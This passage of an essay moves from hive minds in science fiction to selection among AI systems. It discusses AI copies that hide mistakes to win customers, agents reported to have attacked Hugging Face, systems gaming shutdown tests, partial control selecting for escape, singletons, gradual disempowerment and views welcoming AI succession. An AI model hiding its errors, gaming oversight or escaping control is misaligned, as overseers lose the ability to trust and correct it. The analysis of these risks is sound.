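The 1950s produced many examples of both kinds. Giant ants attack people in the film *Them!* (1954), alien pods replace humans with emotionless copies in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (1956), and soldiers fight insect-like "Bugs" in Robert Heinlein's *Starship Troopers* (1959). But in Theodore Sturgeon's *More than Human* (1953), a group of outcasts with different psychic gifts becomes a single, better being, and in Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), the world's children leave humanity behind to join a cosmic mind.

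The best-known hive mind since then is the Borg, the half-machine people of *Star Trek* who first appeared in 1989 and absorb every species they meet. The most recent major example is in Vince Gilligan's television series *Pluribus* (2025). According to the *Pluribus* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, scientists decode a virus from a radio signal, and it links billions of people into one peaceful mind. About a dozen people are immune, including Carol Sturka, a bad-tempered novelist.

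Most novels about human hive societies portray them as repugnant, according to the Encyclopedia's survey, but group minds appear more favourably when they are the next stage of human evolution. Hives that can absorb ordinary people inspire the most dread. Matthews (2023), in *Hive and Distributed Mind*, contrasts hopeful stories of merging with stories of possession, in which an outside mind takes over an unwilling host. Consent seems to explain much of the difference. The last member of Sturgeon's group accepts an invitation to join, while the Borg's victims have no say. *Pluribus* is harder to classify, because the people in its hive are happy but joined without being asked.

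### Communism or conformity?

A common explanation for the horror is that hive minds stand for communism or pressure to conform. Rao's *Graph Minds* lists both among the fears the Borg provoke. Some writers made the connection themselves. Heinlein's narrator describes the Bugs' society as total communism, practised by a species that evolved for it.

Communism doesn't explain these stories very well, though. Wells wrote 16 years before the Russian Revolution, and Clarke and Sturgeon published their more hopeful stories during the Cold War. The Soviet writers Mikhail Emtsev and Eremei Parnov also treated the loss of individuality as a horror in *World Soul* (1964). Fear of conformity explains more of these cases, but it is so broad that almost any story about a group could seem to support it.

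Audiences also interpret stories through their own worries. Gizmodo's *‘Pluribus’ May Not Be About AI, But Vince Gilligan Hates It Regardless* reports that some viewers wondered whether *Pluribus* was about AI, although Gilligan has said he wrote it before chatbots like ChatGPT became prominent.

Rao can't think of a mainstream story that presents advanced collective thinking in a good light. *Star Maker* and *More than Human* do, although neither is as famous as the Borg. Rao also suspects that "Fear of the Borg" discourages people from exploring ways to think together, but he has no evidence that anyone abandoned a project because of it.

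### Keeping in touch

Stapledon's Martians owe their success to communication. *The Martians*, a chapter of *Last and First Men*, describes each Martian as a small cloud of floating specks that coordinate by radio. In a crisis, all the clouds on the planet can become one mind. The first race to manage this exterminated the others because it could act together much better.

The same unity then holds the Martians back. They are nearly identical in character, and their shared mind is no wiser than any one of them. It is also slow to take up new ideas, which begin with individuals and reach it only after most Martians have adopted them. In *Earth and Mars*, the next chapter, Martians who settle on Earth start to think for themselves and realise that people are intelligent. The shared mind on Mars destroys the colony, and does so again several times over the next 300,000 years. Finally, people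 release a germ that they expect to kill both species. It wipes out the Martians and spares only a few human beings.

Much of this is good biology. Better coordination can win a contest between groups, and the Martians suffer from a kind of cancer, in which specks stop responding to the radio signals and multiply without restraint. The specks are the least plausible part, because Stapledon makes them much smaller than viruses, which would leave no room for the machinery of a living cell or for a radio.

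Most later hive minds communicate instantly and without effort. Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) is a major exception. Its Tines are doglike animals, barely intelligent alone, but a pack of about four to eight thinks as one person by exchanging high-pitched sounds. A pack that loses a member loses some of its abilities, but it can recruit replacements and so outlive all its original members. The pack's mind weakens if its members wander too far apart, and two packs that come too close drown out each other's thoughts.

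These limits follow from the physics of sound. Sound crosses three metres in about 9 milliseconds but takes nearly a third of a second to cross 100 metres, so a scattered pack would think slowly even if its members could still hear each other. Sound also limits how much information they can exchange. By the standard formula for channel capacity, ultrasound with a bandwidth of 100 kilohertz and a signal a thousand times stronger than the noise could carry about a million bits per second, some 25,000 times as much as speech. But if each of the 200 million or more fibres between the halves of a human brain carried just one bit per second, together they would carry 200 times as much as the ultrasound.

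In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the Tines are packs of animals whose members share thoughts to form a single mind. No known animal does this, but Vinge is right that a mind's size depends on how its parts communicate. When the Tines learn about radio from human visitors, one pack spreads itself across a castle and feels like a god. The packs don't defeat the humans or lose to them. A young pack and a human boy become inseparable, and together they are more capable than other children.

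Human networks are also limited by attention. If 8 billion perfectly linked people each shared just one second of news a day, one listener would need more than 250 years to hear a single day's news. A world mind would have to ignore nearly everything its members knew, or leave most decisions to small groups. Matthews prefers a version of the second, which he compares to "loose coupling" in software, where separate programs exchange only certain messages and keep their inner workings private.

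### Killing the queen

In Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game* (1985), Earth is at war with insect-like aliens, later called formics. Each queen controls her workers instantly over any distance, so a whole fleet can move in unison. But the workers have no minds of their own, so when a human pilot destroyed the queen's ship in an earlier war, every other ship stopped fighting. Years later a boy called Ender, who thinks he is playing a training game, destroys the planet where the queens live and nearly exterminates the species.

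The strategy makes sense if one member does all the thinking, but no known insect colony works like that. Matthews quotes the biologists Bert Hölldobler and E. O. Wilson, who wrote that there is "no overseer or 'brain caste'" with a master plan. A honeybee queen mostly lays eggs, but the Encyclopedia goes too far when it calls the queen a "helpless sex-slave", because her scent affects the workers, for instance by discouraging them from raising a replacement. If she dies, the workers usually notice within hours and raise a new queen from a young larva, so killing her would weaken the colony only for a while.

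Central control would also make a colony worse at decisions like choosing a nest, which honeybee scouts do by inspecting sites and recruiting one another. The biologist Thomas Seeley, quoted in Gropius Bau (2022), warns of individuals who reduce a group's ability to find varied solutions and reject the bad ones. A queen who did all the thinking would have that effect.

Writers probably keep inventing such queens because they make better opponents. A hero can bargain with a queen, hate her or kill her, which is difficult with 50,000 equal workers. The Borg had no queen until the film *Star Trek: First Contact* (1996), which introduced one who tempts one of the heroes to join her. When she dies, the Borg around her die too.

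### Absorbing everyone else

The Borg grow by capturing people, fitting them with machinery and linking them to the collective, which gains their knowledge. They also adapt to weapons after a few shots, much as Stapledon's Martians adapted between invasions. In a story from 1990, the crew of the *Enterprise* rescue their captain, whom the Borg have absorbed, and use his link to the collective to send a command that puts everyone on the Borg ship to sleep.

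Some ants grow their workforce in a similar way, by raiding other nests and carrying off the pupae, which grow up and work for the raiders. The captives don't produce more captives, so the raids have to continue. A collective that recruited its members mainly by capture would likewise depend on a supply of free individuals. If it absorbed them all, it would have to start raising its own young.

The Borg's defeat is plausible up to a point. A link that spreads knowledge can also spread a fault, and copies of an AI model face the same danger. But living colonies have evolved some protection. When a fungal disease enters an ant nest, the ants change how they mix, which helps keep the disease away from the queen. A collective as old as the Borg would probably have met a dangerous message before.

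The hive in *Pluribus* spreads as an infection and needs no force after the first few days. Its members share all their skills and seem to agree about everything. SelfAwarePatterns' *Maybe we're already part of a hive mind* objects that even one brain is full of competing impulses, so a mind made from billions of brains should be at least as divided. Linking everyone would not remove conflicts of interest either, since even closely related workers in an insect colony fight over who may breed.

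Sharing feelings also has drawbacks. *We Need to Talk About Pluribus*, by The AI Philosopher, points out that one person's pain can make millions suffer in the series. The hive is also too gentle to kill an animal or even pick an apple, and it expects many of its members to starve. It plans to build a huge antenna and send the signal to other worlds. If that worked, the signal would be what reproduced. It could spread from planet to planet even if every population it joined later died out, as a virus can spread even if it kills its hosts.

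In *Childhood's End*, the collective wins completely. Aliens called Overlords bring peace and prosperity to the Earth, but their real task is to look after humanity while its children change. The change begins with one small boy and soon spreads to the world's other young children. They stop being individuals, join a collective mind called the Overmind and destroy the Earth as they leave. In this story, the Overlords are an evolutionary dead end because they can never join the Overmind, even though they are far cleverer than people.

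Clarke's mechanism is the least plausible of these. A caterpillar can turn into a butterfly because its ancestors did so and then bred. No child's ancestors ever merged with an Overmind and then had children, so selection could not have built the ability. The story treats evolution as destiny rather than in Darwin's sense, since no variants compete. Humanity ends without descendants on Earth, so whether it has won depends on whether the Overmind counts as its offspring.

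### Breeding workers, and brains when needed

Frank Herbert's *Hellstrom's Hive* (1973) keeps closer to biology. Nearly 50,000 people live in tunnels under a farm in Oregon. Their leaders breed them for different jobs and use chemicals to keep them obedient. The hive's advantages are secrecy, specialised workers and a willingness to sacrifice any of them. When government agents discover the hive, it survives by completing a weapon powerful enough to deter the government.

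A closed population with controlled breeding could in principle evolve some features of an insect colony. But Herbert's hive has no rival hives, so selection between hives can't have shaped it, and its leaders planned it instead. The weapon is also an odd way for a hive to win, because a few ordinary scientists with the same invention could have threatened the government just as well.

In Bruce Sterling's "Swarm" (1982), an alien colony lives inside an asteroid with many other species that serve it, and none of them seems intelligent. Simon Afriel, a genetically enhanced human, comes to study the colony. He secretly plans to clone the aliens as slaves, according to Writing Atlas' *Swarm*. The colony responds to the threat by growing a huge, intelligent brain. The brain tells him that intelligence is not a winning trait and that another species, once clever, has lost its brains, according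 to Theme Ontology's *Swarm story*. It will breed human workers to defend the nest against the rest of humanity.

Many organisms save energy by building a defence only when they need it. Some water fleas grow spines when they detect a predator's scent, and colonies of one kind of ant raise more soldiers when they meet ants from rival colonies. If a dangerous visitor came once every 1,000 years and took ten years to defeat, a colony that always kept a thinking member would have to feed it for the 990 years it had nothing to do.

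It is harder to believe that the brain would work. Genes that go unused for a long time tend to collect harmful mutations, so selection would preserve the brain's genes only if threats were frequent enough. Human intelligence also takes years of learning to become useful, but Sterling's brain starts work with the memories of its predecessors. No animal is known to inherit memories in such detail. Sterling's idea that selection might favour temporary intelligence is sound, but a real colony would probably have to teach each new brain as well as preserve the genes for it.

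### The creative individual

When people beat a hive in these stories, they often win because one of them has an idea the hive could not have had. Ender wins with a reckless attack that his teachers don't expect. Stapledon's Martians depend on individuals for every new idea outside war and administration.

A discovery often starts with one person, but it does little for others unless they can copy it, as people do in Henrich's collective brain. Groups also need variety to find new ideas. The Martians lack it, as did the identical AI agents in Anthropic's test. A hive whose members differed might be very inventive. Sturgeon's group has separate members for its head, arms and voice, and finally recruits one to be its conscience.

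The human side in these stories is seldom a lone individual. Ender has a fleet that a whole planet paid for and other gifted children to carry out his orders. In Joe Haldeman's *The Forever War* (1974), individuality is the obstacle to peace. Human soldiers fight an alien species for more than a thousand years over a misunderstanding. The war ends only after most of humanity has become a group of clones who share a mind, which lets them talk to the enemy, whose minds are also linked.

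### Stories as evidence

A good story can separate things that always go together in ordinary life. Vinge's packs have one mind and several bodies, and Sterling's colony usually succeeds without intelligence. *Pluribus* separates contentment from a good life. Rhea Seehorn, who plays Carol, told Michigan Public (2025) that nobody in such a world could surprise her into laughing, and that she couldn't imagine "that contentment is the same as happiness". Such stories can help people notice their assumptions. The SelfAwarePatterns post, for instance, came from watching *Pluribus* and wondering whether a real hive mind would be so peaceful.

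A plot isn't evidence of how likely its ending is, because the author decides each side's strengths and weaknesses. The formics lose because Card put all their queens in one place. Lo and Zhao could run their model many times from the same starting point and count how often it ended well for people, whereas a novelist chooses a single outcome.

What makes a story enjoyable can also make it less realistic. One kind of mind might replace another because its population grows 1% faster for a thousand years, but this is hard to make exciting, so wars and sudden infections are far more common in fiction than slow changes in population. The review of "Swarm" in Classics of Science Fiction's *Group Read 27: The Big Book of Science Fiction* (2022) criticises the story's lack of build-up to its ending. This is a reasonable criticism of a story, but a colony that makes a brain only when it needs one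 would show no sign of the brain beforehand.

Fiction writers also borrow from science, so agreement between fiction and science may not be independent support. Sturgeon drew on the psychology of his time, according to Matthews. Sterling credits an uncle who was an entomologist with teaching him to take insects seriously. In a comment published in Halpern (2011), *Alien Contact Anthology*, he says insects "have every likelihood of being here long after us". He may well be right, but the evidence is the roughly 400 million years that insects have already lasted, and his story "Swarm" adds nothing to it.

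## Can this selection be stopped or steered, and should it be?

People who don't want selection to decide which minds survive would have to change one of the things it depends on. Suppose half the copies of an AI system admit their mistakes and half hide them. Customers prefer systems that seem to make fewer mistakes, so each copy that hides its mistakes leads to three new copies, and each honest copy leads to two. In the next generation, 60% of copies will hide their mistakes.

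A developer could prevent this by starting with only honest copies and copying them exactly, which would leave no variation for selection to act on. An authority could allow every copy the same number of successors, which would hold the dishonest share at 50%. Or customers could learn to spot hidden mistakes and buy the honest version, which would reverse the advantage and cut the dishonest share to 40%. In Price's equation, the first two measures reduce the covariance between trait and fitness to zero, and the third reverses its sign.

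### Copying goals exactly

Exact copying looks easy for software because computers can detect copying errors, as in Shulman's example of the space probes. A standard 256-bit checksum, a short code computed from each file, has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of missing a random error.

However, this would stop selection only within one lineage. If a rival lineage with different goals grows faster, the first will become rarer no matter how faithful its copies are. In practice, nobody can yet identify the weights that hold a neural network's goals, so a developer who wanted to freeze the goals would have to freeze everything, including the ability to learn.

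Exact copies also have the same weaknesses, so Hendrycks thinks an AI system that made successors would do better to vary them a little. If copying did preserve goals for ever, it would preserve their faults too. Hendrycks points out that advanced AI built in the 1960s would have taken on the prejudices of that decade, and our own values probably have faults we haven't noticed.

### A single decision-maker

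A lineage could protect its goals from rivals if it could stop them from growing. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-maker at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively control the main features of its territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. It need not be one mind, since Bostrom would also count everyone together as a singleton if they all came to accept the same basic values. But a government of the whole Earth wouldn't qualify if independent space colonies were close enough to challenge it.

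A singleton could change the population's fitness function, the rule that determines how many copies each variant leaves. It might let firms, cultures and AI systems compete freely in most ways but refuse computing power to any that harmed people. Bostrom imagines that a superintelligent singleton might enforce only a few background rules and the people living under it might hardly notice it.

The danger is that the singleton is bad. If a state adopts ruinous policies today, some of its people can emigrate, other states may overtake or invade it, and better ideas may arrive from abroad. None of this could happen to a singleton, because there would be nobody outside it. Bostrom suggests that surveillance and mind control might make such a regime permanently stable.

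Human dictators have never been fully secure, because they depend on generals, police and officials and have to keep competing for their support. A dictator with AI soldiers and officials might not need that support. So the technology that would let a good ruler restrain competition could also remove one of the main limits on a bad one.

In 2005 Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually, partly because human societies have grown from small bands into nation states and international institutions. This trend is weak evidence because large empires have also broken up, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193.

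### Why competitors may not hold back

Without a ruler, competitors would have to restrain themselves. Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) explains why they often don't, even when restraint would benefit them all. Moloch is a god in the Bible to whom parents sacrificed their children, and Alexander uses the name for competition that makes everyone give up something they value.

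In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. The waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. If all of them run a filter that costs $300 a month, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches off his filter earns $999, while the others drop to $699. Every farmer has the same incentive, and if they all switch off their filters, they all earn nothing again.

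Two AI developers could be in a similar position. Each can test a new model thoroughly or rush it out. The table shows invented profits, after subtracting the damage each firm expects from accidents.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 1, B earns 8 |
| **A rushes** | A earns 8, B earns 1 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

Whatever B does, A earns 2 more by rushing, and the same is true for B. So both rush and earn 3, although both could have earned 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

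Selection can produce the same result even if nobody gives in to temptation. On a crowded island in Alexander's essay, rats that spend time on art die out, like the playful minds in Bostrom's imagined future.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people behave completely selfishly, and claims that niceness could win if they were only 95% selfish. Whether 5% is enough depends on the payoffs. In the table, each firm would prefer to test only if it valued its rival's profit at more than 40% of its own. But slightly unselfish people might pay for inspectors, and an average fine of more than 2 for rushing would make even a completely selfish firm prefer to test.

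Restraint is also easier to keep up if the firms expect to compete again. Suppose each firm tests until its rival rushes once, and always rushes after that. Testing is then the better choice if, in each round, there is more than a 40% chance of another. Restraint is therefore hardest to keep up if the firms believe, as some people in AI do, that the next model will decide the winner for good.

### When firms and states need fewer people

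People have some power over firms and governments because both need them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could take this power away even if no AI system ever rebelled. Payment for work makes up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of demand. Someone can buy a coffee because other people are paid to grow, ship and brew it, and because the buyer has earned money by working too. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and firms would have less reason to produce what those people want.

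Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. States funded by oil instead of taxes, which political scientists call rentier states, can more easily ignore their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state funded by taxes on AI companies could ignore its citizens in the same way, and that it would have less to fear from protests if it had AI police.

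This could all happen without anyone planning it. Firms that insist on human approval lose business, as in Hendrycks's advertising example, and a state that keeps people in charge of its defences may fall behind a rival. At first people might grow richer while their share of influence shrank, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities.

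Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful customs have always needed people to practise them, so a custom that ruined its society tended to disappear with it. Ideas that spread among AI systems wouldn't have this limit. Kulveit and colleagues see an early and mostly harmless example in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Stories about Sydney became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

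A remedy in one area can cause trouble in another. If the government taxed AI profits and gave everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them. The paper proposes partial measures, such as tracking how many important decisions firms leave to AI, but states that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

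The argument probably overstates the importance of economic usefulness. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in democracies compete hard for their votes. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, probably because it already had strong institutions. These cases suggest that people can keep political power without being economically necessary, at least if they secure it first. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios also assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. Strikes, elections or wars could interrupt it, especially if millions of people had lost their jobs but could still vote.

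### Laws, treaties and pauses

People have often restrained competition without a world ruler. Factory owners who used child labour could undercut those who didn't, until laws against it applied to all of them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Hendrycks thinks there would have been many more disasters without treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

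Treaties have also failed. The Soviet Union signed the convention banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. Restraint has been easier where inspectors could find violations or where firms had good substitutes, as they did for most of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A data centre that trains the largest AI models is hard to hide, but anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it in private.

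AI companies voluntarily paused some of their training in 2026. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to its post "Path to Astra". Anthropic's post "Improving our alignment and security efforts" describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models in September, the Associated Press reported.

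So firms will sometimes hold back even though it slows them down. But the companies decided for themselves when to stop and for how long, and they acted after things had gone wrong. Their rivals didn't all stop with them, and Google presented a new flagship model within days of OpenAI's September announcement. Semafor had reported in February that Anthropic was giving up its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. That change matches the reasoning in the payoff table. At the end of September, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

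### Motives and institutions

Hendrycks would start by changing what AI systems are rewarded for, though he warns that this easily goes wrong. He gives the example of a dog in Paris that got a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine in 1908. People later realised that it was pushing children into the river and rescuing them for more steaks.

An AI system could avoid relying on one badly chosen goal by consulting a "moral parliament", a simulated group of delegates representing several moral theories. Theories that people find more plausible would get more delegates, and the delegates would bargain and vote. If delegates who wanted only to maximise happiness proposed replacing people with happier machines, those who thought killing was always wrong would refuse, and the two groups might agree to keep people alive and make them happy. A separate program, called an "artificial conscience",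 would block harmful actions.

Hendrycks also proposes a "Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems and people that would act together against any system trying to seize power, much as hunter-gatherers join forces against a bully. It would work only while no single system was stronger than all the others combined, and its AI members might turn against the human ones. He wants strict regulation and international cooperation, and advises against giving AI systems rights in the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which systems spread.

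He accepts that each of these measures has gaps and hopes that, when several are used together, each will cover gaps in the others. But the same trick can defeat every safeguard, and selection makes this more likely because people go on to copy the systems that get past them all.

### Does imperfect control breed escape?

Müller and colleagues conclude that people must directly control AI reproduction. People already do this in the breeder scenario, but the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in its summary of the paper, says that the control must be central and "absolute and complete". Partial control would select most strongly for traits that help a system escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

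Suppose one in a million bacteria resists a drug that kills 99.99% of the others. A population of a billion contains 1,000 resistant bacteria. After treatment, about 100,000 ordinary ones are left, so the resistant share has risen from 0.0001% to about 1%. If the survivors grow back to a billion and the doctor uses the same drug again, about 99% of those left will be resistant. Resistance spreads this fast partly because the drug kills so many of the ordinary bacteria.

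Medicine also has examples of imperfect control that works. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once, because a bacterium that resists one of them is unlikely to resist them all. The measles vaccine doesn't protect everyone who receives it, but the virus has not evolved to escape it since its introduction in the 1960s. Control can last if escape requires several unlikely changes at once and there are few chances for them to occur. This is somewhat reassuring about AI while people still make nearly all the copies, but it would be less so if AI systems could work out the necessary changes for themselves.

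Complete control would be very hard. People all over the world have already downloaded open-weights models, so an authority would have to inspect private computers in every country. An authority that could do this would have much of a singleton's power and be dangerous for the same reasons. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. But people who agree on the principle can still disagree about which measures are cost-effective.

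Rana and Singh make a more modest proposal, which regulators could begin to apply now. Developers of powerful agents would keep lineage records of each system's prompts, memories, tools and modifications. They would be barred from releasing an agent that could acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and would have to pass tests of whether it still allows shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

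These rules would make it easier to notice when a system starts to reproduce without people, which is when Müller and colleagues' stricter controls would matter most. But the rules rely on honest developers, and a criminal wouldn't record a system's pedigree. The signatures would help more if cloud companies refused to run anything unsigned. Developers might also learn to build systems that pass the shutdown tests without being any safer, so regulators would have to keep changing the tests.

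### Should people welcome successors?

Hendrycks expects AI systems to become fitter than people and wants to stop that from determining the future. Some others predict much the same and welcome it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) of a world where humanity has been "swept away by the tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *Robot* (1999) he supported this outcome, describing future machines as "ourselves in more potent form" and saying we should give them every advantage, then "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

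Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the method by which AI systems learn from rewards, said in 2023 that we should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable: no single authority runs the world, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most resources and power.

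The first reason amounts to saying that there is no singleton. The last is the weakest, because a very intelligent system that people can switch off may have no power. Even if succession were inevitable, that wouldn't be a reason to hurry it, just as doctors try to delay death even though everyone dies.

*Instrumental succession* recommends a planned succession. People would stay involved while AI systems improved themselves, and would study how and when to withdraw from particular oversight roles while keeping meaningful oversight of the whole system. It also advises against "unnecessary guardrails" on AI capabilities or on communication between AI systems. That advice is hard to apply because people usually disagree about which guardrails are necessary until they see what happens without one.

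There is a better argument for accepting machine successors than that they are inevitable. Every generation gives way to another whose values it would partly dislike, and few people now wish that their medieval ancestors had been able to prevent this. If machines were conscious, kind and curious, and carried on with science and art, objecting that they weren't made of flesh might be mere prejudice. But this argument only supports successors of that kind, and competition might produce machines that feel nothing. It also matters whether machines take over by depriving people of food and a home, which children don't normally do to their parents.

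The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, one of Darwin's strongest supporters, gave the classic argument against treating evolutionary success as a sign of merit. In his lecture "Evolution and Ethics" (1893), he complained that "fittest" sounds too much like "best". If the northern hemisphere grew cold again, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and other humble organisms. Natural selection produced both our kindness and our cruelty, so we can't use it to decide which to prefer, and "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Huxley thought societies make moral progress by combating the struggle for existence, and he later compared civilisation to a garden, where the gardener protects plants that local weeds would otherwise crowd out.

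Huxley's argument does not show that machine successors would be worse than people. A machine that won every competition might still be wise and happy, but its victory would not be evidence of this. Anyone who wants such a machine to replace people would need some other way to find out what its life was like.
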